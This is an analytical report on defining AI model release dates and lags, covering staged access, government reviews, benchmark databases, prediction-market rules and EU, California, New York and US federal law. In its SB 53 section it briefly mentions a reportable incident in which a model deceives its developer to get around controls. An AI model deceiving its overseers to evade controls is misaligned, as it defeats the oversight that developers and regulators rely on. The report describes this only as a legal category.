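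The drawback is that nobody can record a lasting date immediately. Fable 5 was available again on 2 July, but under the 30-day rule a careful record-keeper would have left the entry blank until the end of the month. A list of recent models would always be missing dates for the newest ones.

Recording the periods of access, such as "public 9–12 June 2026; public again from 1 July", avoids the problem. Readers can work out either date from that record, and also how many days customers had access, which neither date shows. In the 30 days starting on 9 June, customers could use Fable 5 on only 12, counting the partial day on which it went offline. The access curve would rise on launch day, drop to zero three days later and rise again on 1 July.

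The first date still matters after a model is withdrawn, because withdrawal does not undo what people have already done with it. Software that customers wrote with Fable 5 on 10 June still worked on 13 June. Anthropic could withdraw the model only because it ran on servers Anthropic controlled or could have switched off. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had copies on their own machines, and a directive to Anthropic could not have removed them.

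### How much of the delay comes from the government?

A review adds to a delay only if it finishes after the developer is ready. Suppose that the developer would have launched on day *d* and the review ends on day *g*. If the developer waits for the review and then launches at once, the delay caused by the government is

**max(0, *g* − *d*)**

How long a government had a model doesn't determine how much it delayed the release, because the delay also depends on when the review started. A 30-day review that starts 40 days before the planned launch ends 10 days early and doesn't delay the release. If the same review starts 10 days before the planned launch, it delays the release by 20 days.

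*d* is hard to find because companies rarely publish a launch date they then miss. For Sol, there is good evidence that it was 26 June, because Altman wrote that day that OpenAI was starting a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". The reported green light had come by 7 July, 11 days later, and OpenAI launched on 9 July. The government's request therefore accounts for at least most of the 13-day delay, and the last two days may have been preparation for the launch.

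The government may have delayed the release by more or less than 13 days. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, so the planned date of 26 June may already have included some time for the government. But OpenAI also used the preview for more testing by people trying to break the safeguards, and it might have found a problem that would have delayed an open launch anyway.

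Comparisons of companies' caution based on release lags should exclude delays caused by a government. If OpenAI's staff had used Sol for, say, 60 days before 9 July, OpenAI would have chosen about 47 of those days. The full 60 would still measure how far the public was behind OpenAI's staff.

A delay that looks like the government's doing can also come from the developer. OpenAI was following its own safety rules when it slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the plan (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI had concluded that Sol did not reach the "critical" level that triggers those rules, which is another reason to attribute most of Sol's delay to the government.

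### Nationality and location

Companies usually restrict a launch by location. They can estimate a customer's location from an internet or billing address, but neither shows the customer's nationality. The Fable directive restricted access by nationality, so a French student in Boston would have had to lose access while an American on holiday in Paris kept it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

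If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale to Americans after 12 June. It is doubtful that this would count as public access, since the millions of non-citizens in the United States could not have used it. Strictly, the model would not have been public in any country, even though most adults in the United States could have bought it. Recording its access as "Open to US nationals only" would be clearer than a yes or no.

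The directive also affected internal use, because it explicitly covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A company that strictly obeyed such an order would have one internal-use period for its American staff and another for its foreign staff. This complicates the start date of a lag, just as staged access complicates the end date.

For Mythos 5, the government used the nationality of organisations instead. On 26 June it approved access for a set of US organisations, which Bove put at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Anthropic was still negotiating over the remaining Project Glasswing partners, both domestic and foreign, when the controls ended. On 9 July, 27 days after the suspension, Quartz reported that Mythos 5 remained limited to a narrow group of American organisations. A single partner access date can't record that some organisations regained access while others didn't. A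 foreign partner that had switched to Mythos 5 in its first three days would have lost it with no return date, while a competitor in the United States was already using it again.

### Reviews since August

The government had a standing procedure for reviewing new models before the autumn launches. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the administration had finished its voluntary framework by 3 August. Under the framework, officials may get access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

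GPT-6 Astra went through this review. Altman confirmed this in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), calling the process voluntary and adding, "But we of course did it." As in June, OpenAI began with selected organisations, but this time it did so under its own Daybreak programme, and paying customers got Astra a day later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, noted that the US review expressly carries no preclearance power and that Europe has no pre-release check.

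The formula above can't be applied to Astra's review because neither OpenAI nor the government has published the review's start or end date. The review may have run entirely within the weeks when OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards, in which case it added no delay.

It is harder to say which other autumn models the government reviewed. Axios described the leading labs as taking part, and Anthropic had promised on 30 June to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Those statements make further reviews likely but don't confirm one for any particular launch. Outsiders also couldn't consult the framework, which was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell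 which models it covers. The White House cyber office has since withheld all 30 of its records on the framework in a freedom-of-information lawsuit, Reed (2026) reported in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*.

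## Which date do databases, benchmarks and prediction markets record?

Most databases, benchmarks and prediction markets try to record the day the public could first use a model, but their rules differ, and some accept an announcement instead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists two dates for o3 in its benchmark data: 20 December 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated the model, and 16 April 2025, when OpenAI began selling it. The dates are 117 days apart.

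### Epoch AI's dates

Epoch AI's main database covers more than 3,700 models and has a single date column, "Publication date". Epoch defines it as "the publication, announcement, or release date of the model" and does not say which date to use when the three differ.

The loose definition suits a database that includes models nobody outside the developer could use. Epoch AI requires that a model be reliably documented, have a learning component and show evidence of having been trained, but it doesn't require public access. Its database lists DeepMind's Gopher under 8 December 2021 and Google's language model PaLM under 4 April 2022. Epoch labels both "Unreleased", meaning that the public cannot use them, so a column of release dates would have to leave both blank.

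Epoch enters the 15th when it knows only the month, and 1 July when it knows only the year. The first rule can be wrong by up to 16 days and the second by about six months. These errors matter little in a chart covering decades, but either could obscure a release lag of a few weeks. Readers also can't tell a filled-in day from a known one, because companies do announce models on the 15th. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI first showed Sora on 15 February 2024.

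Under this definition, Sora and Gemini Ultra could each have either their announcement date or the date they went on sale. Mythos Preview could be dated 7 April 2026, although the public never got access to it. The definition can also change when other sites copy the data. DataHub, which redistributes it, describes the column as the date a model was published or released. A reader of that copy would have no warning that o3's date is for an announcement.

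Epoch's benchmark data has a second column, "Version release date", which should solve the problem. It often does, but not always:

| Model | Publication date | Version release date | Closer to public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 5 January 2024 | 29 November 2023 | Version release date |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 6 December 2023 | 13 December 2023 | Publication date |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 29 February 2024 | Publication date |
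| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | Version release date |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 9 April 2025 | Publication date |

DeepSeek published its model's weights before the paper about it, so the paper's publication date is 37 days too late as a release date. For Gemini Pro and Grok 3, the version release date is the day developers got access to the API. But people could use Gemini Pro in Bard a week earlier, and paying subscribers to the social network X had been using Grok 3 since February.

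Epoch gives Claude 3 Opus a version release date four days before Anthropic launched it. That date probably comes from the model's technical name, which ends in 20240229. Developers often put a date in these names to identify a version, but it need not be the launch date. The technical name of Claude Opus 4 includes the date 14 May 2025, but Epoch gives the actual launch date, 22 May.

A version release date isn't even proof that a release took place. Gopher and PaLM both have one, despite the "Unreleased" label.

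The two columns can also differ because a company updated a model. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o has a publication date of 13 May 2024, when OpenAI launched the original. The 191 days between its two dates are the time between versions, and GPT-4o was already available throughout. Subtracting one column from the other across the whole table would mix delays like o3's with ordinary updates.

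Epoch AI also revises its dates. In the data it published with an October 2025 analysis, it gave the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 the same publication date as the original R1, 20 January. In its 2026 data, it dates the update 28 May, 128 days later. Researchers who use these dates should therefore record when they downloaded the data.

### Epoch's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one measure of general ability. Epoch AI's chart of the index over time uses one "Release date" for each model: 16 April 2025 for o3, 9 June 2026 for Fable 5 and 9 July 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each date is the model's first day of public access. Epoch AI did not count Sol's limited preview as its release, and Fable 5's suspension did not change its date.

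At least one date in the column doesn't match the model's name. "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" has a release date of 25 January 2024. OpenAI put out one preview version on 6 November 2023 and another in January, and the chart lists the first version's name with the second version's date, which is 80 days later.

Neither Mythos Preview nor Gemini Ultra appears in that data. Epoch AI drops any model with fewer than four benchmark scores, and there are fewer opportunities to test a restricted model, so their absence doesn't show that Epoch considers them unreleased. For the benchmarks it runs itself, Epoch reports results only for models it can test, which excludes models that companies have deployed only internally.

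Epoch sometimes gets access to models before the public. The technical names of some of its GPT-5.5 entries include "pre-release", but the entries are dated 23 April 2026, the day of the launch. That date is sensible for a history of public models, though it doesn't show that somebody outside OpenAI had the model earlier.

Epoch also uses release dates to help decide what counts as one model in its index. It combines results from different settings, such as high and low reasoning effort, only if the versions have the same name and came out on the same day. It therefore scores the May, August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o separately. The same rule would have separated the o3 that OpenAI demonstrated in December from the one it sold in April.

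### METR and LMArena

METR's page on time horizons, its measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, covers "public frontier language models". For its trend line, METR uses the day each model became public rather than the day METR tested it, so the trend doesn't depend on when a company invited METR to test its model.

The page also has a log of when METR added each result, which is easy to mistake for a list of releases. METR added o3 on its launch day, but took 15 days to add Claude Opus 4.6, 36 to add GPT-5.4 and 77 to add Gemini 3 Pro. METR has limited capacity and warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. When it added the early version of Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it still had no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, though both had been on sale for at least two weeks.

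METR's usual rule gives no date for Mythos Preview, since the model never became public. A chart could use the date of the test in March, the partners' access in April or the result in May, but none of these is a public release date. The word "early" in METR's label at least identifies the version that was scored.

LMArena lets the public try some models before their launch. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Developers can enter unreleased models under code names. LMArena's policy has been to keep such a model off its public leaderboard until people can access it elsewhere, through downloadable weights, an API or a public service.

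GPT-4o's public access date is better recorded as 13 May 2024, when OpenAI launched it, although visitors to Chatbot Arena could come across the model about a week earlier under the name "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". This earlier access was arguably public, since nobody had selected the visitors, but they could not choose the model for a particular job and might ask many questions without being matched with it. The earlier date is the right one for studying when ordinary people first saw what the model could do.

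A leaderboard's first score for a model can date from before the launch and its first published score from after it, so neither date is a reliable substitute for the one in the developer's launch notice.

### Two versions of Mythos Preview

In its analysis of Mythos Preview's cyber skills, Epoch AI labelled the two versions "Mythos Preview (Early)" and "Mythos Preview (April)". It used "Mythos Preview" without a label only for the April version, which partners received.

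The separation mattered because Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, and different testers had used different versions of Mythos Preview. Its score on a Microsoft benchmark, which asks models to write rules for detecting attacks, came from the early version. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in a browser component, came from the April version. The April version was much stronger, so averaging results from the two would have described neither accurately.

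Epoch estimated that the April version was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, which overlaps with the interval of 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. The estimate for the April version may be somewhat low because Epoch had to leave out one of the model's best results. The UK AI Security Institute had reported that the April version completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Epoch couldn't include this result because its index required the average number of steps completed, which the institute had not given.

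For the April version, Epoch used 7 April, the day Glasswing participants got access, and described the model as "released" to them. Its cyber analysis therefore includes a partner release that its general chart omits. That is reasonable for a study of the strongest cyber abilities outside Anthropic, since Mythos Preview is its main subject. But a reader who combined the two datasets would mix partner access dates with public ones.

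### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers also use release dates to estimate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed models, which run only on servers their developers control or authorise. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that the average gap since January 2023 was three months. It later estimated an average gap of four months for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

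For each day in the period, Epoch did the following:

1. It found the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available by that day.
2. It looked back for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.
3. It counted the days since that date.

Epoch then averaged the results. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark data. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older leading closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This generous test gave an average gap of four months. The gap would be six months if the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's.

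The comparison includes closed models only if they have enough public benchmark scores to receive an ECI, so it normally leaves out models that only a company's staff can use. Epoch points out that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so the true gap may be larger.

Leaving out a new, restricted model affects the gap between open and closed models more in points than in time. Epoch found an average difference of 8 points between the best model and the best open-weight one, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Adding Mythos Preview on 7 April would probably have increased that difference immediately. It would not have changed that day's gap in time, which is counted from when open models fell behind older closed models.

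The dates of those older models matter more. If a closed model is announced on 1 January and goes on sale on 1 April, and no open model has matched it by 1 June, open models are two months behind measured from the sale date and five months behind measured from the announcement. Epoch describes release dates as "observed without uncertainty", but that is true only after someone has decided which event counts as the release.

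The gap looks larger on private benchmarks, whose questions are kept secret so that developers can't train on them. In 2026, open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on eight mostly private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 months on nine public ones. These figures come from a simpler method, which measures the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score and an open model reaching the same score. The scores are usually set five percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 matched several of its scores on 20 January 2025, a gap of about 4.3 months.

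Here "closed" means available only through an API, and the clock starts on the public release date. o1-preview counted as released despite its name, because customers could use it. A model that a company used only internally would not start a clock, because the benchmark would have no score for it. The analysis left out comparisons where the benchmark lacked an important model that would probably have changed the result.

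Part of the difference between the private and public results probably comes from developers tuning open models to well-known tests. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. But the private figure could be too high because testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

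None of these estimates measures how far open models are behind the systems inside the leading companies. If open models are four months behind public closed models, and staff at a closed company get its models two months before the public, open models are about six months behind what those staff are using.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market needs a written definition of release before the launch, because people are betting money on the date. Polymarket, a large prediction market, let people bet on when OpenAI would release GPT-5.6. Its rule, reproduced in Polymarket Explorer's *When will GPT-5.6 be released?*, required OpenAI to make the model available to the general public. In more detail:

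- An open beta counted, and so did a waitlist that anyone could join, provided OpenAI admitted people on a rolling basis.
- A closed beta or any other private access did not count.
- Specialised and cheaper versions counted, including "mini" models.
- A direct successor to GPT-5.5 with a different number, such as GPT-5.7, counted, but GPT-6 did not.
- A model name that appeared on OpenAI's website by mistake or as a placeholder did not count.

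The limited preview on 26 June 2026 fails this test because only about 20 approved customers could use the model, even though OpenAI announced it officially. The market was still open on 1 July, according to *Will GPT-5.6 be released on July 2, 2026?*, Orrery's page tracking one of the contracts. That day, traders gave a 3% chance of a release on 2 July and a 7% chance of none before August. Under the rule, a bet on a release by 30 June should have lost and a bet on 9 July should have won.

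Those percentages are weak evidence of what informed people expected. Trading in the 2 July contract had totalled only $60 in the previous 24 hours, and the gap between its buying and selling prices was 4.3 cents, more than its 3-cent price.

The rule usually gives the public access date as defined here, but two of its provisions can move the date earlier:

| Launch | Date under Polymarket's wording | Public access date |
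|---|---|---|
| Bard | 21 March 2023 | 10 May 2023 |
| o3 | 31 January 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| Mythos Preview | None | None |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 September 2026 | 4 September 2026 |

Bard's date moves 50 days earlier because Google opened a waitlist in March. The date for o3 moves 75 days earlier because OpenAI released o3-mini, a cheaper model, before the full one. The GPT-5.6 rule would have counted o3-mini as a qualifying version, so a trader who bet on April could have lost even though the full o3 came out that month. Counting cheaper versions made no difference for GPT-5.6, because its cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, came out on the same day as Sol.

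Polymarket used the date in US Eastern Time. If a company opened a model at 10 pm in California, the release would count as the following day, which matters when each contract covers a single date. The rule did not specify whether "general public" included people who had to buy a $200 subscription, or whether access in one country was enough. OpenAI's statements were the main source for settling the market, with news reports as a check. In an unclear case, holders of a digital token called UMA would decide.

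A market that counted any outside access as a release would have been harder to settle. The preview was public knowledge on 26 June, but some outsiders had used GPT-5.6 before then, and OpenAI had not said when they started. Traders could check a public launch by trying to use the model.

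## Which release date do laws use?

China's approval rules apply once a company offers a service to the public, but the European and American rules start earlier. Under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a developer's main duties for a new model begin when the first outside customer gets it, so a preview for a few partners can trigger almost all the duties that a public launch would. New York's RAISE Act will work in much the same way from 1 January 2027. The US executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary review, with its timing counted back from the day trusted partners get the model.

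### The EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, which can do a wide range of tasks, from an AI system, such as a chatbot built on that model. Article 3 defines three events:

- *Making available on the market* means supplying a system or general-purpose model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.
- *Placing on the market* means making it available in the EU for the first time.
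- *Putting into service* means supplying a system for first use in the EU, either to the organisation that will use it or for the developer's own use. This term covers systems but not models.

The main duties for a general-purpose model begin when its developer places it on the market. The developer must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the Act classes the model as a "systemic risk", the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

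None of the three definitions mentions the public. A developer that sells access to a single company in Paris has placed its model on the market. Access through free credits, like those Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners, also counts. The public never got Mythos Preview, but it may legally count as being on the EU market, depending on whether Anthropic supplied it to any partner for use in the EU.

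Customers outside the EU don't count, so the legal date can also fall after the public access date. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give examples of how a general-purpose model can reach the EU market, including an API, a download, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website and a mobile app. The first of these to open in the EU sets the date. Anthropic opened its API to European developers before it offered them Claude.ai, so the API date is the legal date by this test.

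The guidelines also treat a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Screening job applicants in Dublin would probably meet the second condition, while drafting office memos would probably meet neither. Writing the code for the company's chatbot is harder to classify, because people could have written it instead. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and a court could disagree.

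Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model is placed on the market or a system is put into service. An evaluator such as METR can therefore normally test a model without triggering the law's obligations. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a developer would struggle to use it for a pilot in which partners run the model on their own live software. Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company that plans to sell its model would find it hard to show that this was its sole purpose.

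Under the EU AI Act, a developer may have to notify the European Commission about a model before anyone uses it. The notice is due within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of the developer learning that it will. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and a developer can estimate that number before training starts.

A developer's deadline to comply also depends on when its model was placed on the market. If a general-purpose model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, its developer has until 2 August 2027 to meet the duties for such models. For newer models, the duties apply from the day they reach the market. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. METR's earlier access would not have counted as placing GPT-5 on the market, because testing before launch is exempt. If OpenAI had sold the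 model to even one European customer in July, it would have had until August 2027 to comply.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines deploying one as making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". It sets no minimum number of recipients and doesn't require payment.

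Under this definition METR's test of Mythos Preview in March was not a deployment, but giving the model to Glasswing partners to scan their own software was. Likewise, OpenAI deployed GPT-5.6 Sol by the start of its limited preview on 26 June 2026, not at the public launch on 9 July. (Both examples assume that the models exceed the computing threshold.)

The exception is less clear when a partner does both. A developer could try to present almost any preview as an evaluation, since the developer learns something from how partners use the model. The phrase "primary purpose" makes that difficult if partners pay for the model and keep the work it does for them. The exception may or may not cover the external pilot users of Mythos Preview.

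A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report, which can be a system card, must state "the release date of the frontier model" and cover the model's intended uses, restrictions, supported languages and types of output. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk.

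SB 53 doesn't define "release date". If the term means the date of deployment, a report on a partner preview should give the day the first partner gets access. If it means the date of public release, the developer would have to predict a date that may be months away, or leave the date blank for a model like Mythos Preview. The first reading fits the rest of that section of the law better, since the report is due by deployment and the developer knows that date. A developer could avoid the problem by giving both dates and labeling each.

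The developer must report again if it deploys a "substantially modified version" of the model. The law largely lets large developers define this phrase, but they must describe in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough. If a developer gives partners a model in April and sells it to the public in June with the same weights but new filters, whether the June release requires another report may depend on the developer's own framework.

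SB 53 also sets rules for the period before deployment, though most apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. These developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, protect unreleased weights from theft and review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

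Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, even if the model has never been available outside the company. The law defines these incidents narrowly, and most categories require that someone has already been hurt or that a catastrophic risk has materialized. An exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

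### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the entire original text, so 2025 descriptions of the law are unreliable. The codified version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

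The new text brings New York's law close to California's. Delaney and colleagues describe the two laws as "substantially identical", which would make partner access the trigger in New York too. The computing and revenue thresholds are almost the same. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license or host somebody else's model are not frontier developers. Amazon, for instance, would not have taken on a frontier developer's duties under this law by adding GPT-6 Astra to Bedrock.

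The date when New York's law starts to apply to a model could depend on location. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the law as applying to developers that make their models available in the state. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* uses the wider phrase "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. If a developer has staff in New York but no partners there, the first description suggests that the law doesn't yet apply to the model, while the second suggests that it might.

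It is also unclear whether New York would require a report for a launch that straddles the new year. If staff began using a model on 1 November 2026, partners got it on 11 December and the public got it on 9 February 2027, the developer would have first deployed it before New York's law took effect. The developer could argue that no report is due because the February release adds users but is not a new deployment. That argument would fail if the February version were substantially modified. California would have required a report by 11 December in any case.

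### The US executive order

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), never uses the phrase "public release" and does not define "release". It told federal agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework through which developers could do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
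2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones are covered. A model could therefore far exceed California's computing threshold and still not be covered.

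The word "other" in the second item implies that the government is a trusted partner, and the first to get the model. The 30 days come before the date when other partners get access, not the date of public release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) agrees and adds that the wait for public release can be longer because it usually follows the partner stage. Press accounts have blurred the difference between the two dates. For example, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News described vetting for up to 30 days before models' "public release".

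The order doesn't cover a developer that skips the partner stage and sells directly to the public. Presumably the 30 days would then come before the public launch, but the text refers only to partners. The order's stated purpose for partners is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A company testing a model as a writing assistant doesn't obviously fit either provision.

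Developers have no legal duties under the order. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at officials' request, before the framework existed.

Because the administration has kept the finished framework secret, outsiders cannot check whether it uses the same reference date as the order. Conner said it was also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration withheld the framework's records despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy Project, the nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

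Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute. In August the Center for American Progress described two recently introduced bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of the same problems. The center wants a law that would let a president temporarily restrict a model, subject to public disclosure and court review.

### One model under all four

Suppose a company's staff use a new model from day 0, 50 paying partners use it from day 40, and the public can use it from day 100. The company has revenue above $500 million, and the model exceeds California's computing threshold. At least one partner is in the EU and another is in New York. The RAISE Act is already in effect, the executive order covers the model, and the company volunteers for the full 30-day review.

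| Regime | Day 0: staff | Day 40: partners | Day 100: public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Unclear; depends on what staff do with the model and where | Model placed on the market; main duties begin | No new starting date |
| SB 53 | Internal-use rules apply | Transparency report due | Another report only if the model is substantially modified |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
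| Executive order | No duty; government access could begin on day 10 | The release from which the 30 days count back | No separate step |

By day 100, the company should have met nearly all the duties that come with a new model. If it had assumed that "release" meant public release, it would have published its California report 60 days late.

The EU date is the easiest to move. If all 50 partners used the model only in the United States, the company would not place it on the EU market until day 100 at the earliest. If the company also delayed the European launch by another 60 days, the date would be day 160. The date could also be as early as day 0 if staff in the EU used the model for work essential to a product.

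In California, the state may hear about the internal use late. If the company sent its last quarterly summary the day before staff began using the model, the next would be due around day 90, 50 days after partners got access. The company would have to report an incident sooner, within 15 days of discovering it, so one discovered on day 5 would have to be reported by day 20.

The executive order's timetable depends on whether the unpublished framework follows the order's wording. If the 30 days are counted back from partner access, the government could get the model on day 10. If they are counted back from public release, as the Associated Press described it, the government would get the model on day 70, a month after 50 private companies. It is hard to see how officials could help choose the partners that late. Government testing on day 10 would not itself trigger a California report, because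 its main purpose would be evaluation.

### Do these laws cover internal use?

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper argue that companies' use of their own models can escape the oversight these laws are meant to provide. They identify three gaps:

- **Scope.** Laws don't make clear which internal uses they cover. SB 53 refers to using a model "extensively" without defining the word, and the boundary between exempt research and ordinary work is vague in the EU.
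- **Timing.** Laws tend to require assessments at fixed points, but a company can retrain an internal model and connect it to new tools continuously, with no launch to mark the change.
- **Information.** Regulators can't tell which internal models exist. They would need that information to know what to ask for, and only oversight could give it to them.

Kwon and Casper attribute the gaps to ideas borrowed from product regulation, in which a company develops a product, then sells it, and the danger comes from customers using it. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site. They also examine a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which has the largest gap in scope. Under that bill, regulators could enforce the rules only after a company released a system externally, no matter what the system could do in-house.

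Delaney and colleagues put more weight on what the laws already contain. They point out that both state laws require large developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them. For the EU, they rely partly on the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's definition of "use" includes use by the developer, and signatories must assess whether a model could automate AI research. They must also tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop other models. But the code binds only the companies that signed it, and Kwon and Casper note that the detailed report on a model is due when the developer places it on the market.

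The EU dispute depends on a few provisions, which Pistillo analyzes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. The simplest argument that the Act covers internal deployment is that "putting into service" includes a developer's "own use". The Act might also apply because the company or staff using a system are in the EU, or because somebody uses the system's output there. The argument against coverage relies on the two research exemptions. Pistillo thinks the provisions can be read together without conflict, but still calls coverage an open question.

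The case for the exemptions is strongest when researchers are studying the model and weakest when it does a company's legal or personnel work, which is neither research nor testing. Using a model to build its successor falls in between, because it is research in the ordinary sense but also how the company makes its next product.

The two readings are easier to reconcile for California. Delaney and colleagues are right that SB 53 covers internal use, and they accept that it sets no minimum standard for the plans companies must follow. Kwon and Casper's criticism about information still holds, because the state gets summaries rather than the underlying test data and has no independent way to verify them. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers go further and write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

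SB 53 is also unlikely to help outsiders measure release lags. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their internal risk assessments, but lawmakers replaced this requirement with confidential summaries, according to a California Legislature analysis. The public transparency report must include a release date, but it doesn't have to include the date staff began using the model.

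## How much does the choice of date change the measured lag?

Choosing a different release date can triple the measured lag for a launch, or leave the lag with no end at all. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Counting from that day gives these results:

| Event that counts as release | Date, 2026 | Days from internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Partners have Mythos Preview | 7 April | 42 |
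| The public gets Fable 5 | 9 June | 105 |
| Fable 5 returns after its suspension | 1 July | 127 |
| The public gets Mythos Preview itself | None | No end date |

The lags could be slightly off, because a small testing group had the model just before 24 February and Anthropic has not published the partners' exact start date. Both errors are probably small compared with the 63 days between the partners' start date and Fable 5's launch.

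A bigger problem with the lags of 105 and 127 days is that they start with one model and end with another. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, and Anthropic's system card for them includes examples of staff using Mythos 5, so internal use of the new model began before 9 June. If it began on 10 May, for example, Fable 5's own lag would be 30 days.

### From announcement to public access

Few companies publish an internal-use date, but the days between announcement and public access can be counted without one. For five launches with disputed dates, the counts are:

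| Product | Announcement | Public access | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 |
| Gemini Ultra | 6 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 | 64 |
| Bard | 6 February 2023 | 10 May 2023 | 93 |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 |
| Sora | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 298 |

The median is 93 days and the mean is 117. If the announcement counts as the release, all five values are zero.

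The five cases were chosen because their release dates are ambiguous, so these figures do not describe AI launches in general. Developers often announce a model and open it to the public on the same day, as they did with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o's text features, Llama 4 Maverick and Fable 5. Adding those five launches to the table would cut the mean to 58.5 days and the median to 6.5 days, and one more same-day launch would bring the median to zero.

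The announcement date can be ambiguous too. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as an upcoming model on 7 August 2026, 28 days before the public could use it, but published the launch notice only one day before. Astra could therefore appear near the top of the table or a little below GPT-5.6, depending on which date counts as the announcement.

### Other models with a known period of internal use

Mythos Preview has a start date exact to the day, but for other models the evidence gives only a rough period.

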